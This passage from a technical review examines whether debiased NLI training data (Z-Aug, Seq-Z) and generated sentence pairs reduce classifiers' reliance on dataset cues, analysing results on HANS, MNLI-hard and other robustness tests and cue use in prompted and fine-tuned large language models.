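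They tested the fine-tuned models on 11 sets other than SNLI, divided into a harder and an easier group. The harder group consists of the sets on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, including Adversarial NLI, WANLI and a set of implied entailments, in which the hypothesis follows only from what the premise hints at. The easier group includes MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent, over five training runs for each fine-tuned model.

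| Training data | GPT-4o-mini, harder | GPT-4o-mini, easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash, harder | Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.75 | 83.03 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| 10,000 SNLI pairs | 59.62 | 79.63 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| With short, simple pairs | 58.81 | 83.29 | 64.40 | 83.63 |
| With long, simple pairs | 58.43 | 82.46 | – | – |
| With long, complex pairs | 60.87 | 82.24 | 68.72 | 83.53 |

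Replacing 15% of the data with simple pairs improved accuracy on the easier sets by 2 to 4 points but lowered it on the harder ones. Using complex pairs instead improved accuracy on both groups. Accuracy on SNLI itself hardly changed, staying above 92% for both models.

One of the researchers read 50 examples of each kind and rated their difficulty from 1 to 10. The short, simple pairs averaged 3.40, below the 3.84 of ordinary SNLI pairs, and the complex pairs averaged 4.52. A longer premise was evidently not enough, since models trained on the long, simple pairs did no better on the harder sets than models trained on the short ones. The labels were wrong for 12% of the complex pairs, compared with 4% of the simple pairs and 4% of SNLI pairs.

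For complex pairs, the eight-answer check raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder sets from 58.61% to 60.87%. It made almost no difference for simple pairs in the style of MultiNLI genres, whose labels are presumably easier to get right. Most of the gain for complex pairs came from the implied entailments, where accuracy rose from 50% to 61%, so the check helps less widely than the average suggests.

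The benefit of complexity also depends on the model. Training on complex pairs improved Gemini's results on all six of the harder sets. For Cohere's Command R, complex pairs lowered the average on those sets from 59.48% to 58.24%, and simple pairs lowered it further, to 56.45%. Command R was too slow to write its own pairs, so it was trained on pairs written by GPT-4o-mini, which may have affected its results.

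### Choosing uncertain pairs from the original corpus

The same study tested whether the 1,500 replacements have to be synthetic. The researchers ran the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 further SNLI pairs and used those with the least certain predictions as replacements. This raised accuracy on the harder sets to 61.07%, slightly above the result with complex generated pairs, but accuracy on the easier sets reached only 80.28%. Gains with five runs were too variable to be statistically significant, but with 20 runs the gain on the harder sets was significant, at 0.9 points.

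Uncertain pairs are also more often mislabelled. The researcher who read the samples disagreed with 24% of the labels on uncertain pairs, compared with 4% on ordinary SNLI pairs and 54% on pairs that the model misclassified. Training on the misclassified pairs gave no improvement on the harder sets. People had labelled all of these pairs, so a filter that keeps uncertain machine-written pairs without human review would probably do worse.

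Keeping only the uncertain pairs that the model got right, much as a label filter would, brought accuracy on the harder sets back down to 59.51%. This suggests that confirming labels with a classifier discards the most useful examples. But the evidence is weak, because about 70% of the drop comes from one test set on cause and effect, where results varied widely between runs.

Generated pairs seem to help mainly by adding variety. When the researchers started from MultiNLI, which already covers five genres, complex pairs still added 1.6 points on the harder sets but almost nothing on the easier ones. The topics did not need to match the test data, since pairs in the style of MultiNLI's own genres were no better on MultiNLI than pairs about the 51 unrelated topics.

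These test sets differ from SNLI in subject, length and difficulty as well as in their cues, so the gains do not show that the models rely less on cues. RoBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, averaged 42.6% on the harder sets, 17 points below GPT-4o-mini with 10,000 pairs. The researchers conclude that classifiers this small are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research, though they acknowledge that the larger models may have seen some of the test sets.

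On the harder sets, even the best replacement data recovered only a little over a quarter of the points each model lost when fine-tuned on SNLI. GPT-4o-mini lost 5.13 points and regained 1.45 with the uncertain SNLI pairs, while Gemini lost 10.95 and regained 2.82 with the complex generated pairs. Prompting either model without fine-tuning still worked better on this harder kind of data.

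## Testing whether the trained classifier relies less on cues

Accuracy on unfamiliar NLI data depends on subject, length and difficulty as well as cues. To test cue use more directly, Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on their debiased versions of MultiNLI and tested it on the two MNLI-hard sets, on HANS and on the seven-part suite of Liu and colleagues. They then repeated most of these tests with stronger classifiers.

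### MNLI-hard

The table gives accuracy in percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test sets and on their hard subsets.

| Training | Matched | Matched, hard | Mismatched | Mismatched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | 84.11 | 75.88 | 83.51 | 75.75 |
| Z-Aug | 85.12 | 78.60 | 84.09 | 78.51 |
| Par-Z | 83.27 | 79.19 | 82.95 | 78.49 |
| Seq-Z | 83.41 | 79.19 | 83.17 | 78.44 |
| Original MultiNLI, product of experts | 84.69 | 77.54 | 83.75 | 78.33 |
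| Z-Aug, product of experts | 85.38 | 80.03 | 84.53 | 79.28 |

Z-Aug gains 2.7 points on the matched hard set and 2.8 on the mismatched one, and it slightly beats the original corpus on the ordinary test sets. Seq-Z does about as well on the hard sets but loses 0.3 to 0.7 points on the ordinary ones. On SNLI, Seq-Z also lost accuracy elsewhere but had a clear lead on the hard items, whereas here it has almost no lead.

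Each of these test scores comes from a single classifier, the best of five runs on the development data, because MultiNLI's test labels are private and its leaderboard limits submissions. On the development data, the five-run averages show nearly the same gains for Z-Aug (2.6 and 2.5 points), with standard deviations below 0.8. However, Wu and colleagues used the hard development sets while designing the method, which may have slightly inflated these gains.

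Product of experts on the original corpus gains 1.7 points on the matched hard set and 2.6 on the mismatched one. Combined with Z-Aug, it gains 4.2 and 3.5 points. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains on the matched set, but only about two thirds of the sum on the mismatched set. Wu and colleagues chose different product-of-experts settings for each hard set, so the scores in one row don't all come from the same classifier.

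Some older methods that change only the training objective come close to these results. Confidence regularisation, which makes a classifier less certain about training pairs with strong cues, scored 78.3% and 77.3% on the hard sets, with no drop on the ordinary ones. These hard-set scores are 0.3 and 1.2 points below Z-Aug's.

### HANS

The largest gains are on HANS, whose items make word overlap misleading half of the time. These are BERT-base's scores, with standard deviations over five runs except in the two single-run rows:

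| Training | HANS |
|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | 54.36 ± 2.56 |
| Z-Aug | 62.57 ± 5.91 |
| Par-Z | 65.11 ± 5.62 |
| Seq-Z | 67.69 ± 3.53 |
| Original MultiNLI, product of experts | 63.40 |
| Z-Aug, product of experts | 68.75 |

The standard deviations are large because HANS scores depend heavily on the random choices in a training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported large differences on HANS between models with similar MultiNLI accuracy. Even so, Seq-Z's gain of 13.3 points is nearly seven standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

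The gain for product of experts is less certain, because Wu and colleagues may again have used the test scores to choose among their 42 combinations of settings. If all 42 were equally good, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs, the best would still score more than five points above the average by chance. But Mahabadi and colleagues had reported 66.3% for the method, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

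A classifier that scores 67.69% still relies a lot on overlap. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT-base on MultiNLI ten times. The model averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the items. These figures imply that it was right on about 97% of the items where the overlap rule holds and only 7% of those where it fails. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy on the two halves separately. If their classifiers also got 97% of the first half right, Seq-Z raised accuracy on the second half from about 12% to about 38%, and the classifier still followed the rule on most of those items.

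Debiasing SNLI improved scores on HANS much less than debiasing MultiNLI did. RoBERTa-base gained 5.0 points with Z-Aug MultiNLI, but it scored 65.32% after training on the original SNLI and 66.87% after training on Seq-Z, a difference of little more than one standard error. Filtering had lowered the z-statistic of complete overlap in SNLI from 117 to 17, so a large drop in a cue's z-statistic evidently doesn't ensure that a classifier stops using the cue. SNLI's short captions may contain too few sentences with the structures that HANS tests, regardless of how the labels are distributed.

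### The adversarial suite

On the suite of Liu and colleagues, average accuracy rises from 71.2% to 75.4% with Seq-Z, but the parts differ widely:

| Part | Original MultiNLI | Z-Aug | Seq-Z | Gain from Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 70.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 | +1.4 |
| Misleading surface patterns | 73.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 | +4.1 |
| HANS | 53.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | +13.4 |
| Misleading words across both sentences | 64.8 | 69.1 | 71.1 | +6.3 |
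| Synonyms, antonyms and more general words | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.1 | +3.6 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.3 | +0.7 |
| Stress tests | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 | +0.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 | +4.2 |

HANS accounts for 45% of the total gain, and the other six parts improve by an average of 2.7 points. Two of the larger gains are on small sets. The 4.1-point gain on the set with misleading surface patterns amounts to about 15 items, and the 6.3-point gain on the set with misleading words amounts to about 41.

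Scores on the stress tests hardly change, which is surprising because three of the four components alter word overlap, negation or length, all of which the cue filter measures. This may be because the tests add irrelevant text, and balancing overlap or negation across labels doesn't give a classifier any examples of clauses it should ignore. Wu and colleagues report only a combined score, so a gain on one component could also be offsetting a loss on another.

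Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower kind of extra data, pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped. With these pairs added, BERT scored 86.8% on the swap test, more than with any of the generated datasets, but its average over the whole suite was lower, at 73.6%.

### Smaller gains with stronger classifiers

Wu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, using Seq-Z for SNLI-hard and Z-Aug for the other tests. The table shows their gains, in points, alongside BERT-base's gains from the same data. The MNLI-hard figures for BERT-base are from the development sets, and those for the other three models probably are too. The ALBERT-xxlarge results come from a single run.

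| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 2.48 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| MNLI-hard, matched | 2.56 | 1.40 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| MNLI-hard, mismatched | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| HANS | 8.21 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| Average on the suite | 3.1 | 2.26 | 0.94 | 1.27 |

RoBERTa-large gains less than one standard error on matched MNLI-hard and 1.8 on HANS, so either gain could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method generalises to larger models and could improve future ones. The average gain stays positive, but the trend across the table gives little reason to expect much improvement in stronger models.

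Z-Aug improves stronger models less, and only partly because they have fewer errors left to correct. On matched MNLI-hard, it removes 11% of BERT-base's errors and 2% of RoBERTa-large's.

The label filter may be another cause, because it was a RoBERTa-large classifier. A new RoBERTa-large classifier would probably learn little from the pairs that passed the filter, because it would find most of them easy. But BERT-base learns from labels that a stronger classifier has checked, which could improve its accuracy on hard items even if the cues stayed the same.

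The gain on SNLI-hard declines more slowly than the gains on MNLI-hard. This could be because of a difference between the corpora, or because Seq-Z also removes cues from the human-written pairs. Training the larger models on Seq-Z MultiNLI would show which, but Wu and colleagues don't report that experiment.

Changing the classifier improved accuracy on these tests more than changing the data did. When both models were trained on the original MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 21 points above BERT-base on HANS and 9 points above it on matched MNLI-hard. No debiased dataset improved BERT-base by as much.

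### Tests built around the filtered cues

These tests favour the method because they target the cues that its filter removes. Hypothesis-only predictions define SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard and are the strongest feature on the filter's list. The list also includes lexical overlap, which HANS targets. The gains are therefore good evidence that BERT-base relies less on those cues, but much weaker evidence about any others.

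Debiasing a model against one cue can increase its reliance on others, as Ravichander and colleagues found in earlier work cited in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*.

A gain on a test also does not show which cue was responsible. *UNMASK* (2026) introduces a method that searches for cues automatically and keeps those that pass statistical checks. With ordinary training on MultiNLI, BERT-base correctly classified only 9.5% of the HANS items on which the lexical overlap rule fails. Product of experts raised this to 40.1% when its cues were single words, none of which measures overlap. It reached 54.3% with the automatically discovered cues, which include length ratios and combinations of features from both sentences. The 54.3% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and the 40.1% comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the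 two cue sets is uncertain. But the comparison with ordinary training suggests that a classifier can improve on an overlap test even when its training does not directly target overlap.

Test sets from unrelated sources are a useful check, provided there are several of them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured whether improvement on one such set predicts improvement on another in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other NLI datasets. A model that improves on its own corpus tends to improve elsewhere too, so they estimated how much of each score could be explained by accuracy on that corpus, then correlated the remainders between datasets.

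The correlations followed no general pattern. Scores on two test sets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, and larger models weren't more consistent. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with many shared words, where chance was 50%. Gains on other test sets therefore can't be inferred from a gain on HANS. However, these comparisons are between stages of training rather than different training sets, so they don't show that Wu and colleagues' gains fail to transfer.

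### Less reliance on cues, or better training data?

Even on items where a known cue fails, accuracy can rise because the classifier has become better at the task in general. Suppose that it follows a cue on a share *c* of the items and compares the two sentences on the rest, with accuracy *a*. Suppose also that the cue is always wrong on hard items and always right on the others. Then:

accuracy on hard items = (1 − *c*)*a*

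accuracy on other items = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

The difference between the two scores is *c*. More varied training data might raise *a*, which would improve both scores and leave the difference unchanged. Relying less on cues would shrink the difference.

MNLI-hard makes up about 46% of the matched test set, judging by how often the hypothesis-only fastText classifier was wrong. On that assumption, accuracy on hard items is about 15 points lower than on the others with the original corpus, 12 points lower with Z-Aug and 8 points lower with Seq-Z. The implied value of *a* stays between 89% and 90% with Z-Aug but falls to about 86% with Seq-Z. According to this rough model, Z-Aug helps because the classifier uses cues less. Seq-Z reduces cue use further but makes the classifier worse at comparing sentences, perhaps because some of the MultiNLI samples are nonsense.

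The model is too simple to establish whether the classifier relies less on cues. Hard items may be difficult for reasons other than cues, which would make *c* too high. *Don't Learn, Ground* also objects that a classifier may use an informative premise even when the hypothesis alone would be enough, so its own test replaces the premises with uninformative ones.

With such premises, any remaining difference between the two groups of items must come from the hypothesis. In the paper's experiments, RoBERTa seemed to use several properties of the hypothesis, including modifiers. A system that turns the premise into an image and answers questions about it seemed to use only the mention of things an image can't show. For example, it tended to label a hypothesis about boys "trying to escape an incoming storm" as neutral. Wu and colleagues could run the same test on their classifiers, and the difference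 between the groups should be smaller after training on debiased data.

Another check is to train on equal amounts of data. When Wu and colleagues cut Seq-Z to the size of SNLI, its gain on SNLI-hard fell from 2.5 points to 2.0, so the extra data explains little of that gain. They report no such control for MultiNLI, where the debiased datasets are about 1.9 times as large as the original.

The missing control matters most for HANS. Min and colleagues note that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score without any new data. Wu and colleagues trained for up to five epochs, and five epochs on Seq-Z involve about as many updates as nine and a half on the original MultiNLI. Some of the 13.3-point gain may therefore come from longer training. Training on the original corpus for the same number of updates would show how much.

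Contrast pairs that share a hypothesis, like those of Román Jaimes, can also separate the two explanations, but they should come from a different source than the training data. Proebsting and Poliak trained hypothesis-only classifiers on one chat model's hypotheses, and the classifiers scored much higher on other chat models' hypotheses than on SNLI. Chat models therefore seem to share cues, so cues learned from one may raise scores on a test set written by another.

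Wu and colleagues don't report training a new hypothesis-only classifier on Seq-Z, which would test the data rather than the finished classifier. If the hypothesis-only classifier did no better than chance, cues in the hypothesis would be of little help to the main classifier, although it could still use cues that involve both sentences.

### Cue use in prompted models

Recent large models can do NLI from a prompt, without task-specific training on SNLI or MultiNLI. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. Neither study included examples in its prompts.

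| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 |

All four models beat Min and colleagues' BERT-base on HANS by a wide margin, but even GPT-4o gets nearly a fifth of these simple template sentences wrong. GPT-4o's MultiNLI score isn't comparable with the others because it was told to answer only "yes" or "no". Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the other models' HANS scores by about 3 to 4 points.

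A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better understanding, even for a prompted model. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs made small differences in wording look larger, so GPT-4o answered "no" more often. This helps on HANS, where small differences often matter, but hurts when two sentences say the same thing in different words.

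Sun and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 relies on cues by having it label 3,000 MultiNLI pairs whose sentences were very similar in meaning, split equally among the three original labels. GPT-5.1 labelled 40.7% of them entailment and 24.0% neutral. For pairs with low similarity, it labelled 24.7% entailment and 44.0% neutral. Sun and colleagues treat any departure from one third as evidence of a cue. The pattern fits a cue, but doubtful labels in MultiNLI could also produce it. When two sentences are nearly identical in meaning, a careful reader may well choose "entailment" where an annotator chose "neutral".

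They then wrote a benchmark in which several cues all point to entailment: a short hypothesis, high overlap, high similarity, a word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. Each item contains three or five of these cues, and random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
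| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

With five cues, accuracy is low for every model, and letting the models reason before answering barely improves it. Sun and colleagues conclude that combined cues still mislead even the strongest models.

The labels make this conclusion less secure. In the five-cue set, the premise of a neutral item gives a person's occupation and a name like Alex, which can belong to a man or a woman. The hypothesis then calls this person "he". The intended label is neutral because the premise never states that Alex is a man, but most readers would take "he" to mean Alex, and SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same scene encourages this. A model that reads the items this way could get every neutral item wrong and still score 67% by getting the rest right. Since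 the five-cue scores are below 67%, the pronoun can't explain all the errors, but it may explain many of them.

### Cue use after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a large model rely more on cues in the training data. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) studies a cue that Wu and colleagues' feature list doesn't measure directly. In entailments, the hypothesis tends to use more common verbs than the premise, and in other pairs it tends to use less common ones. The difference is small in MultiNLI but large in a dataset of automatically extracted entailments that Cheng and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

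They split a separate test set into pairs that follow the pattern and pairs that go against it. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which summarise performance across decision thresholds.

| Model | Follows pattern, before | Follows pattern, after | Against pattern, before | Against pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
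| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the three smaller models on pairs that follow the pattern but barely improved them on the others. The 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues report consistent results after fine-tuning on other NLI datasets, including MultiNLI.

This cue is partly legitimate. Whispering to a friend entails talking to the friend, and "talk" is both more general and more common than "whisper". A filter that removed the pattern completely might remove many ordinary entailments. The same problem arises with negation and overlap.

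Fine-tuned models also do poorly on HANS when trained on few examples. The best model in the tests by Boglioni and colleagues, OLMo2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 61.5% after training on 128 MultiNLI pairs and 66.7% after training on 128 SNLI pairs. These models may not have fully learned the task from so few examples, so some of their errors may have causes other than cues.

### Where debiased training data is still useful

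A prompted model needs no NLI training set, so Wu and colleagues' method does not directly help it. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* found that prompting without fine-tuning was also more accurate on difficult, unfamiliar data. For labeling a moderate number of varied sentence pairs, prompting a strong model would now be better than building a debiased corpus for BERT.

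Training a classifier makes more sense when there are millions of pairs to process, because a small model is much cheaper to run. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters. Trained on Z-Aug, it scored 78.7% on HANS, compared with 76.2% for Qwen3-235B without examples in the prompt and 79.8% with three. But RoBERTa-large already scored 75.7% when trained on the original MultiNLI, so most of its performance comes from the classifier rather than the debiased data.

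Large models that need fine-tuning, for instance to follow a labelling convention, may benefit more from filtered data. They are often fine-tuned on far fewer pairs than the debiased datasets contain, and those pairs could come from a filtered set. Neither Zhang and Pavlick nor *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* fine-tuned a model on cue-filtered pairs. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on 10,000 ordinary SNLI pairs and another on 10,000 Seq-Z pairs, then compare the two copies on SNLI-hard, human-written contrast pairs and several unrelated datasets.
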